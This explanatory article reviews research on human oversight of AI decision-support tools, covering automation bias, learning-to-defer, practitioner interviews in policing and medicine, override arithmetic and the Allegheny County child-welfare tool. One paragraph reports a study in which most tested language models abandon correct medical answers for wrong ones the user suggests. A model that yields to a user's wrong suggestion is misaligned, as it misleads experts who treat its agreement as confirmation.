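# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decision support: what experts ask for and whether it works

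## What AI decision support is and where the expert comes in

AI decision support is software that gives a person a flag, score, ranking, recommendation or draft text to inform a decision, which the person then makes. A radiologist who reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas is using decision support, as is a judge who sees a risk score before ruling on parole. The idea predates the current generation of AI. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), interest in computer-based decision aids surged in the early 1980s, and early studies already found that some users followed the aids' advice when it was clearly wrong.

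The expert is a practitioner, such as a doctor, criminal investigator or social worker, who is trained in the field of the decision and not in machine learning. A decision has a "human in the loop" if this person must review, correct or make it before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human had to prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises a consequential action; and to machine learning, where the human's input helps to train the model. All three meanings are still in use, so a lawyer and an engineer can both ask for a human in the loop and want different things.

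### One case from input to outcome

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 1,000 case files, such as referrals to a social services department or reports to a police unit. Of these, 100 need action, but nobody knows at first which ones. A tool screens all the files and flags 120.

The process starts with the data in a file, such as form fields, the record of earlier contacts and perhaps some free text. A model fitted to past files with known outcomes turns this data into an output, typically a number between 0 and 1. The office sets a threshold, and a file that scores above it gets a flag. Designers can present the same score to the expert as a bare flag, a percentage or a place in a ranked list, or show it with the features that raised it. The expert reads the file, looks at the flag and decides. A decision that departs from the tool's output is an override. Weeks or months later,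 the office may record how the case turned out, and the developers may use that record and the expert's corrections to update the model, but neither step is automatic. If an unflagged file needed action and nobody opens it, the office may never discover the miss, and the data for the next version of the model won't show it.

A tool at the UK's National Crime Agency works in much the same way. It supports crime linkage, which means establishing whether the same offender committed several crimes. In the usability study *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts received a ranked list of candidates with the model features behind the ranking, and frequently checked the candidates against traditional behavioural analysis.

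In the invented office, 80 of the 120 flags are right. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Needs action | Needs no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 flagged files, 80 need action, or 67%, a share that machine-learning researchers call precision. The tool finds 80 of the 100 files that need action, so its recall (doctors would say sensitivity) is 80%. Overall accuracy is less informative because a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 files, or 90%, while this tool is right on 940, or 94%. The office could lower the threshold to catch some of the 20 missed files, but this would also produce more false flags. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of missed cases and needless reviews in the office's work, not on the model.

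### Three places for the expert

How much an expert can do about the 40 false flags and the 20 misses depends on where in the process the expert acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human roles mainly by how they causally affect the decision. A human in the loop is a "gate" because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A human *on* the loop is a "switch" because the process runs by default, and the person can stop it or change its output. If the expert is away for an afternoon, nothing happens under an approval rule, but everything goes ahead under a veto rule. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto, but Baum and Laux regard that step as a change of kind.

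In the first arrangement, a plain gate, the expert decides every case. In the example, the expert reads all 1,000 files, sees which ones the tool flagged, and can in principle catch both kinds of error. But offices buy such tools to save reading, so they may well open only the 120 flagged files. The tool has then in effect decided the other 880, including the 20 that needed action, even if the written procedure gives every decision to a person. A related problem has arisen under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

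Under the second arrangement, the tool decides some cases and passes the others on. The research goes back to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites as an early study of systems that may decline to predict. The simplest rule passes on the cases where the model is uncertain. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) points out that this rule ignores how good the expert is, and that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert. Other methods therefore train a second model to estimate whether the expert would be right, and compare the expert with the first model. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) learn two functions from samples of the expert's past decisions: a classifier that predicts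 the answer, and a "rejector" that determines whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They tested the method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were synthetic, so that result depends on assumed expert behaviour and does not show that the method works in a clinic. If the tool in the example decided 850 files and passed on the 150 it was least sure of, the expert could correct only the errors among those 150.

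In the third arrangement, the tool acts on all files and the expert monitors it, with the power to intervene. For example, an early-warning system in intensive care issues alerts by itself, and the clinician overseeing it can change the alerts' priority or adjust the thresholds. Monitoring is not necessarily less work than deciding. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" to argue that monitoring requires sustained vigilance from someone who has lost the practice and engagement that come with doing the task.

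None of these positions guarantees that the person in it does anything useful. Someone who must click "approve" on every file can still do so without looking. Baum and Laux therefore take the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to mean that the overseer needs more than a position, and must also have the preparation and the means to step in effectively. They conclude that a well-prepared monitor may give better protection than a perfunctory approver. For decades before the present tools arrived, psychologists and engineers had studied whether approvers are perfunctory.

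### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from three ways it goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

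Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, here whether the expert's decision follows the tool's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what the expert does. An investigator with a long queue may follow a tool she has little trust in because checking its output takes too long, while a colleague who trusts the tool may never find time to open it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people use a tool at work.

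Trust can also be too high or too low for what the tool can do. It is calibrated when it matches the tool's accuracy on the case at hand, not just on average. An expert who thinks every flag in the example is two-thirds likely to be correct is right about the tool's average accuracy, but this doesn't help them identify the 40 false flags.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They warn that neither can be identified from agreement with the tool alone. In the example, two experts could each override the tool on 60 of the 1,000 files, and so agree with it 94% of the time, but differ in accuracy. An expert who overrides exactly the 40 false flags and the 20 misses gets all 1,000 decisions right, while one who overrides 60 correct outputs gets 880 right.

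Under-reliance is often understandable. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses did not consider how rare the condition was. If only 10 of the 1,000 files needed action and the tool kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, it would flag 8 files correctly and about 44 wrongly. Precision would fall from 67% to about 15% with no change in the model. An expert who had checked those flags for a month might reasonably stop reading them.

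Automation bias, a narrower concept related to over-reliance, is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong prompt despite contradictory information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both types of error with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six further occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed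 it 3.92 times on average.

Students in the same experiment still did better overall with the aid, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 without it. The aid therefore reduced total errors, even though it caused some that would rarely have occurred otherwise. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive trust alone does not easily explain their over-reliance. These students had little at stake, but a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

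### Fixed outputs and written answers

The tool in the example is a classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of outputs, here "flag" and "no flag". Once the outcome is known, each output is either right or wrong, so its errors can be counted. A large language model instead generates text in response to a request. Given the same file, it might write a summary, propose a next step and cite passages in support, and the expert can then question the model.

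Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why over-reliance is harder to detect and prevent when a model gives a written answer. The answer can be partly correct, say with the right chronology and a wrong diagnosis, so users may need to accept some parts and reject others. False statements can be as fluent and confident as true ones. Because the model can attempt almost any task, users may assume it is competent at all of them. A reliable measure of uncertainty is also harder to compute for a page of prose than for a choice between two labels. Such tools can still help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, though, as the title indicates, they also followed some wrong answers.

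Questioning an AI tool is a limited safeguard, because the tool can change its answer to match what the expert suggests. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions in two ways: with all the options at once, or with two options first and the wrong alternatives suggested one by one. On each of three question sets, at least 14 of the 17 models ended with lower accuracy in the step-by-step version. GPT-5.2, tested in January 2026, lost only 2.3 percentage points on a set of difficult cases from medical journals, but 29.5 points on the same set when "none of the above" was the right answer. The test deliberately suggests wrong answers, and a clinician's suggestions will usually be better. Still, models that had at first held back from choosing an option often switched to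 a wrong suggestion about as readily as to a right one, so a model's agreement with an expert's proposed diagnosis is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Four demands

Four demands recur when researchers ask practitioners what they would need from an AI decision-support tool, and one UK study includes all four. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve criminal investigators about a system intended to help them analyse large volumes of material.

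- **Decision:** people should validate the system's output, and the researchers think full automation very unlikely in this field.
- **Confidence:** a score should show how likely the output is to be correct. One investigator preferred a tool that admits when it is unsure.
- **Reasons:** a summary report should explain the output.
- **Feedback:** the system should learn from the investigators' interaction with it, since criminal behaviour and official guidance both change.

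The same investigators wanted the system to reduce their manual work and their exposure to distressing material. Checking its output takes time and may require them to look at that material anyway.

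## What practitioners ask for in interviews and surveys

Researchers have asked intensive-care staff, radiologists, family doctors, security personnel and business owners similar questions. The investigators' four demands come up in these groups too, but practitioners mean different things by them and differ in what they would give up to get them.

### Twelve investigators, 827 requirements

Nowack and colleagues recruited their twelve investigators from three teams in one UK law enforcement agency. All three teams investigate the type of crime the system targets. Interviews lasted up to 90 minutes. Confidentiality rules prohibited recording, so one researcher asked questions while another took notes. The quotations in the paper are therefore the interviewers' summaries and may not match the investigators' exact words.

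A software engineer and a forensic psychologist then went through the notes separately and listed every requirement they found. After the team discarded duplicates and requirements outside the project's scope, 827 remained. The team measured agreement between the two coders with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It ranged from 0.42 for the first interview to 0.86 for the tenth. If the coders would have agreed on half the items by chance, those values would mean they agreed on 71% and 93% of them. The total of 827 counts distinct requirements, so it doesn't show how many investigators shared each one.

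One investigator preferred a slower tool that got more right, and defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person does. This is a broader meaning of accuracy than the 94% figure in the invented office. Another had used a tool that found the right material along with many false positives, and had yet to see one that matched manual interpretation. Two others named ease of use when the researchers asked which quality mattered most.

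Several investigators wanted a report that justified the output, but they differed on how much detail it needed. One asked for enough context to understand the decision fully, while another would accept a few key elements to go back and review.

Only one investigator, in the first interview, asked for a confidence score and for a tool that indicates when it is unsure. The same investigator wanted the option of making a decision manually and liked the idea of dragging items around on the screen so that the tool could learn from this. The two coders agreed least on this interview. They settled their disagreements by discussion, so the list of requirements may well be right, but one interview is weak support for a general claim that investigators want confidence scores.

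Human checking has broader support. In notes from six of the eleven interviews (one of them with two participants), investigators expected a person to review the output or finish the task. Two were willing to spend time giving feedback, and one of these was willing to explain why they had changed an output. Investigators also wanted someone to review the tool itself. One suggested doing this once a year, and another suggested every month or every year. They also expected the categories it predicts to need updating, because a category can become irrelevant even if the model still recognises it perfectly.

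### Reasons and trust in medicine

When surveyed, almost all hospital clinicians say they want AI to give reasons for its outputs. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

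The other 53% included respondents who were neutral about AI's reliability, since the median answer was the midpoint of the scale. The 79% reported that explanations raise their trust, but the researchers did not test this by showing explanations to only some respondents. When every respondent rates something as important, the rating does not show what they would give up for it. On a separate list of six conditions for adoption, respondents rated an undisturbed workflow highest (a mean of 4.47 out of 5), slightly ahead of good outcomes for patients (4.35) and clear recommendations (4.14).

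Trust also depended on the patient. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% of respondents would somewhat or strongly trust AI recommendations. The share fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Darla and colleagues infer that clinicians want more human judgement where more is at stake, and suggest introducing AI tools in lower-risk care first.

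Their interviews with five physicians and advanced practice providers, who worked through a case of septic shock, complicate that plan. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for steps that follow a protocol, such as the first infusion of fluids. They were more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to give to raise blood pressure, often on condition that they could trust the data. Five people are too few to outweigh a survey of 57. Still, clinicians may be most willing to trust a tool when it is least useful to them. If so, an easy introduction on the ward would reveal little about intensive care.

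Another reason family doctors wanted an explanation is that they have to discuss the decision with the patient. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 professionals in England's West Midlands about patients with several long-term conditions. Thirteen were general practitioners (GPs) or GP trainees, and the others were nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians. The researchers described an invented patient who needed an antidepressant that would not clash with her other medicines. They asked the GPs how they would normally choose one, and then how they would use the output of a planned AI tool. One GP wanted the tool to compare the risk of bleeding on one drug with the risk of weight gain or higher blood pressure on another, so that he could discuss the trade-off with her.

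Nine of the 20 said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if it came with its rationale. The difference between this result and the 57 out of 57 in Atlanta is probably due more to method than to medical specialty. A questionnaire asks every respondent to rate transparency, whereas Cooper and colleagues counted the people who discussed a theme in conversation, so the other eleven did not necessarily object to explanations.

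Radiologists who use AI every day are more specific about the reasons they want. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of using such tools for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts, most of them university researchers. The radiologists wanted the tool to show where on the image there might be a problem and how confident the prediction was, and some also wanted to know the reason for it. They did not ask to understand the algorithm. They also wanted to know the tool's known weaknesses. For example, a tool that uses only the image may wrongly label a case as tuberculosis, because that diagnosis typically requires the patient's history.

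The AI experts agreed on the heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks suspicious areas, and on the confidence level. They also wanted to tell users about the training data, such as which diseases it covered and in what proportions. That information can explain why a tool does badly on a whole group of patients, but it is less help to a radiologist deciding whether a particular shadow is a nipple or a tumour.

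### Who decides and who answers for it

In Cooper and colleagues' interviews, 16 of the 20 participants insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient oversee any decision the tool advises. The clinicians in Atlanta showed a similar preference when choosing between mock alerts. The alerts came from a trial in which an algorithm identifies infected patients who may do better on a different infusion fluid. One version had "accept" and "reject" buttons. In the other, the software had already replaced the order, and a clinician who disagreed had to cancel the change. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred the first version, which makes the clinician a gate rather than a switch in Baum and Laux's terms.

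Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for transparency. Some were tired of the term. Darla and colleagues point out that clinicians and patients may reasonably expect to know where a recommendation comes from. They also caution that each pair of alerts differed in several features and that every participant saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers work on the trial that supplied the alerts.

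In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had introduced AI into its X-ray service, ten individually and ten in two focus groups. The software marked each film as normal or abnormal. Doctors could act on a "normal" film straight away, while "abnormal" films went to radiologists for a same-day report. Doctors could override either route. Radiologists still reported on every film eventually, and the clinic could call a patient back if they found a problem.

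To miss fewer cases, the clinic's team had lowered the threshold for "abnormal" from 0.15 to 0.10. An earlier validation at that setting had found a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity (the share of normal films correctly left unmarked) of 71.7%. In ten weeks of use, the tool marked 410 of 587 films, or 70%, as abnormal. Doctors noticed that it "overcalled", and some preferred to wait for the radiologist when it marked a film as abnormal. Many found it most useful for plainly normal films, because they could send those patients home sooner.

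The doctors accepted the arrangement largely because a radiologist would look at every film. The validation figures support their caution, since only 91.3% of the films that the tool marked normal were normal. Doctors who doubted their own reading of X-rays tended to wait for the radiologist's report whatever the software showed, so the tool made the least difference to them.

Practitioners' requests were partly about legal responsibility. One doctor objected that without the radiologist, the whole responsibility would fall on the family doctor. In England, three of Cooper and colleagues' participants worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, while two thought the tool's record would help them justify a decision. One GP was happy for software to flag options in amber, green or red, but not to make the decision while he remained liable. Practitioners who ask to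 keep the decision are therefore also asking to keep legal responsibility for it, which some would like to share.

Maas, Franssen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, found the same connection in two focus groups in the Netherlands, with 16 clinical and six AI professionals. Participants proposed a human in the loop six times in one group and five in the other, for example as an answer to the problem of who is accountable. The two groups met at the same time with the same two topics in front of them, yet they dwelt on different things:

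| Topic | Mentions in group A | Mentions in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 6 | 5 |
| Safety and accuracy | 12 | 1 |
| Explainability | 0 | 4 |
| Legal liability | 0 | 6 |

If the researchers had held only the first group, they might have concluded that eating-disorder specialists do not care about explanations. Such counts depend heavily on where the conversation goes. Some participants also co-authored the paper.

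### What belongs on the screen

The radiologists in Thailand read about 31 chest X-rays a day on average, and their requests reflect this workload. Several said they look at the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI, and return to the film where its result differs from theirs. Many therefore wanted to switch the heatmap on only after their first reading, and some asked for the marked image to be the same size as the original. One was annoyed when the software produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding, and another wanted each highlighted area to show which abnormality it stood for. The heatmap helped family doctors in Singapore locate a single abnormality, but when several areas lit up at once, one doctor could no longer decide what to do.

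Some of the radiologists supported confidence scores, though at least one valued them less than the heatmap. One trusted the tool more when it showed its confidence, and another paid the score little attention. Radiologists also wanted to know how the tool calculates the score. An AI expert warned that a high score for a finding does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place.

Ophthalmologists at a German clinic made similar requests after trying a mock-up. In *From Insights to Interface*, Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025) asked five of them, with between one and 22 years of experience, to think aloud while they worked through eye scans with simulated AI suggestions. All five preferred suggestions worded as facts to suggestions worded as questions. Four wanted the suggestions kept separate, below their own notes. They saw no point in a suggestion that repeated what they had already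 written, and one asked what a blue box on the scan was marking. A single default display is unlikely to suit both junior and senior doctors, because the less experienced ones valued the overlays for learning, while senior specialists wanted speed and tended to ignore suggestions that added nothing.

Practitioners were willing to give feedback but wanted it to take little effort. The radiologists called feedback a must because the software kept mistaking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease, and they had no quick way to report these errors. One of the ophthalmologists wanted to give a reason for rejecting a suggestion, "maybe in one line". The AI experts wanted more detail, since a comment on the type and location of an error helps developers more than a click on "wrong". But one of them noted that adding a click to a task that a doctor performs 100 times means 100 extra clicks.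 As a compromise, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose one click to confirm or reject a suggestion, with an optional comment.

### Security, retail and social work

Outside medicine and policing, practitioners put more weight on who controls the tool's settings. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) draws on focus groups and interviews with security personnel, local business owners and police about systems that analyse data such as video. The sites included universities, detention facilities and shops. The researchers sorted 269 insights from these discussions into requirements, perceptions, concerns and constraints.

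Participants hoped for help with staffing levels, schedules and sales, and for figures to back up decisions they had previously made by intuition. They wanted the system to support their judgement and leave the decision with them. Explanations mattered for trust here too, as did privacy and compliance with regulations. Participants worried more about errors when a system was more likely to influence an important decision. A false alarm in a shop can lead staff to treat an ordinary customer as a suspect, and participants expected such mistakes to have legal and organisational consequences. Mafi and colleagues identified this greater worry by sorting statements and did not measure it, but it resembles the drop in trust for sicker patients in Atlanta.

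The participants preferred that only designated people control the core settings, while ordinary users could see how alerts arise and review them. In the invented office, a caseworker would see why a file got a flag but could not move the threshold. This prevents caseworkers from each running their own version of the tool, but it also means that a caseworker who reads 40 false flags has to persuade someone else to do something about them. The researchers counted insights rather than people, so a few talkative participants could account for much of any theme.

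Social workers took part in the design work in the study *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025). That paper cites *Improving human-AI partnerships in child welfare* (2022), by Kawakami and colleagues, which covers workers' practices, their difficulties and the decision support they would like.

### Where the demands conflict

The wish for little extra work is about as widespread as the wish for human control, and it pulls against most of the others.

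| Demand | Who raised it | What it competes with | Who sees it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes or checks the decision | Investigators, hospital clinicians, family doctors, security staff and business owners | Saving time | A GP who would not double-check the tool |
| Reasons for the output | Investigators, most clinical groups, security staff and business owners | Speed and an uncluttered screen | Doctors who ask first for validation figures |
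| A confidence score | One investigator, radiologists | Attention to the image | A radiologist who looks mainly at the heatmap |
| Feedback that improves the tool | Investigators, radiologists, an ophthalmologist | Time per case | AI experts, who want more detail than a click provides |
| Little extra work | Investigators and most clinical groups | Reasons, checking and feedback | An investigator who would wait longer for a more accurate result |

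In Atlanta, seven of the 11 interviewees chose an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the research over a brief one, and two wanted a short message with a link. One nurse would read the short version during a shift and open the studies when she had time. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recommend the same principle, which designers call progressive disclosure. The screen first shows the finding, its location and the confidence level, with details about training data and validation a click away. This keeps the screen clear, but it is unclear whether busy clinicians open the details in the cases where the tool is wrong, and they can't know in advance which cases those are.

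Checking conflicts even more directly with saving time. One GP in Cooper and colleagues' study would trust the tool highly, assuming it had gone through the right clinical governance, and would not double-check it because that would defeat the purpose. A GP trainee would check everything herself because she feared that relying on the tool would make for lazy practice. Eleven of the 20 participants took a middle position and would feel comfortable when the tool suggested something familiar. That rule is understandable, but it means they would scrutinise surprising recommendations and miss mistakes that look familiar.

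Some doctors seem ready to accept evidence of accuracy where others ask for reasons. A doctor in Singapore wanted to judge the AI like any other medical investigation, by its sensitivity, its specificity and what the researchers had compared it with. A briefing on the AI's sensitivity reassured a colleague. A radiologist in Thailand said she tends to trust the tool on findings where she knows it is very accurate. These doctors treat software the way medicine has long treated tests, which it uses because they give good results. But none of them said outright that an unexplained tool would be acceptable, and the radiologist also wanted to know where the answers come from.

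This position is limited because validation figures describe an average and don't identify which outputs are wrong, as with the 40 false flags in the invented office. Explanations might help if they differ between right and wrong outputs in a way the expert can recognise. Doctors who want validation figures are asking whether to use the tool at all, while those who want explanations are asking whether to believe it in a particular case.

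### Stated wishes and actual use

Many of these practitioners were commenting on tools they had not used. In Cooper and colleagues' study, 18 of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, and 35 of the 57 clinicians in Atlanta had never used it in practice. The investigators described a system still in development, and the ophthalmologists saw simulated outputs. People who had worked with a real tool made more concrete requests, which interviews with newcomers alone may miss. The doctors in Singapore wanted a comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays, since software that highlights a patch of pneumonia cannot show that the patch is shrinking. They also wanted to discuss a film as they would with a radiologist.

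Experienced users are a selective group too. The radiologists in Thailand all used AI daily, so the sample left out anyone who had tried it and given up. In Singapore, the interviewer was a family physician, and several of the researchers worked at the same clinic as the participants. One of the researchers had overseen the introduction of the tool, although he stopped attending after two sessions. Most of the studies relied on volunteers, and Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because they had also recruited through posters and word of mouth. Clinicians with strong opinions or an interest in AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

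In Atlanta, 79% of participants saw over-reliance on AI as a risk to patients, while most participants in Thailand thought too little trust was the more common problem. Both groups may be right about their own workplaces, but neither had data on how often colleagues accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. The radiologists' routine of reading the film before consulting the AI is also self-reported, and the researchers did not observe it.

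Giving practitioners what they ask for can also make a tool less effective. Darla and colleagues call this the preference-effectiveness paradox and apply it to the alert that ten of their 11 interviewees chose, which waits for the clinician to press "accept". Such an alert leaves the judgement to the clinician, but earlier research on decision support suggests that clinicians follow optional alerts less often than intrusive ones. Some of the clinicians who asked for the button may therefore never press it in a busy intensive care unit.

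## Keeping the decision with the expert

Experts who want the final say often argue that the data leave out something important. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots try a tool for choosing another airport when a flight cannot land at its destination. One pilot wanted the software to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and let the crew weigh the airline's preferences and their own familiarity with the airports. Another pilot disagreed and wanted the software to recognise when an emergency justifies exceeding a limit. Seventeen pilots asked exactly what the tool took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach.

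Such context matters more for some decisions than for others, even within a single job. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds and presented 25 physicians with cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors start antibiotics by protocol as soon as they suspect sepsis, and they saw little for an AI tool to add. Deciding how much fluid to give later depends far more on the doctor. The physicians were more open to help with that decision, though many doubted that software could account for everything that makes a patient complicated.

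Some experts also cite responsibility and professional skill as reasons to keep the decision. One pilot insisted that "the human is the master in the system", while others did not feel that recommendations threatened their authority, because questioning the system is part of the job. A physician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted to look through the patient's data before any software described the patient's condition. If Bainbridge was right that people who stop doing a task lose the practice they need to supervise it, reviewing the data first also preserves the physician's ability to notice a wrong output.

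People want some control even when they have no professional role to defend. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants were offered a statistical model and knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether participants chose the model.

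The benefit of allowing adjustments comes from participants who would otherwise have rejected the model altogether. The adjustments themselves may not have improved the forecasts, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's changes often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. An office that already requires its staff to use a tool has less to gain from letting them make small adjustments, though it may gain goodwill. In a third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process.

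### Five ways to arrange it

Designers can leave the decision with the expert in several ways, and some tools combine them.

| Design | In the invented office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The caseworker can depart from the flag, perhaps with a reason or a supervisor's approval | An extra step also discourages justified overrides |
| Manual mode | The caseworker switches the tool off for a file | The tool cannot catch the caseworker's own mistakes |
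| Expert first | The caseworker records a decision and then sees the flag | It takes longer, and people may stick to their first view |
| AI first | The caseworker sees the flag before reading the file | The flag may steer the reading |
| Support without a recommendation | The tool arranges the records and highlights unusual entries, but gives no flag | Highlights can steer the reading too |

### When an override improves the result

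When the expert and the tool disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so always overriding the tool helps only if the expert is right in more than half of those disagreements. If the tool is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, an expert who always overrides it gets 40 right, 20 fewer than one who always accepts its answer. More generally, if the tool is right in a share *p* of *n* disagreements, always overriding changes the number of correct decisions by *n*(1 − 2*p*).

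Suppose these 100 disagreements come from the office's 1,000 files, and that a caseworker working alone would agree with the tool on the other 900, with both right on 880. The tool is then right on 880 + 60 = 940 files, as before, and the caseworker on 880 + 40 = 920. They are equally accurate where they agree, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. If an expert is less accurate than the tool overall, overriding it at every disagreement must therefore produce more errors than always accepting its answer.

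Such an expert can still help by being selective. If the caseworker overrides only the 30 flags she is surest about and is right on 20 of them, she adds 20 correct decisions and loses 10, raising the total to 950, which is better than either of them alone. The most she could reach is 980, because both are wrong about the remaining 20 files. Her overrides therefore improve the total only if more than half of them are right, which depends on how well she can tell her good disagreements from her bad ones.

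The threshold of one half applies only if all errors are equally serious. If a missed case does five times as much harm as a needless review, adding a flag reduces total harm whenever it is right more than one time in six. Decisions with several options also differ, because the expert and the tool can disagree and both be wrong.

The condition is hard to check. The office needs to know what the expert would have decided without the tool, which it can learn from manual mode or an expert-first design. It also needs to know how the case turned out, but the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome.

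### Overrides in child welfare and bail courts

The best-known field evidence for overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. It uses administrative records, such as earlier contacts with child welfare and criminal history, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. When the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave the home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong, partly because database queries had returned zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases.

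De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The data covered 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool was introduced. Workers responded to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the investigation rate for cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%.

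But the workers did not blindly follow wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families, and opened a case or provided services in more than half of the investigated cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it wrongly labelled.

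De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Workers heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people who start the job with the tool would do as well. The tool showed only a number, which may have made workers more inclined to check the records, although showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner.

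The study shows that experienced staff can partly make up for a faulty tool, but not that they would improve on one that works properly, because their overrides were judged mostly against the score the same model should have produced. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned.

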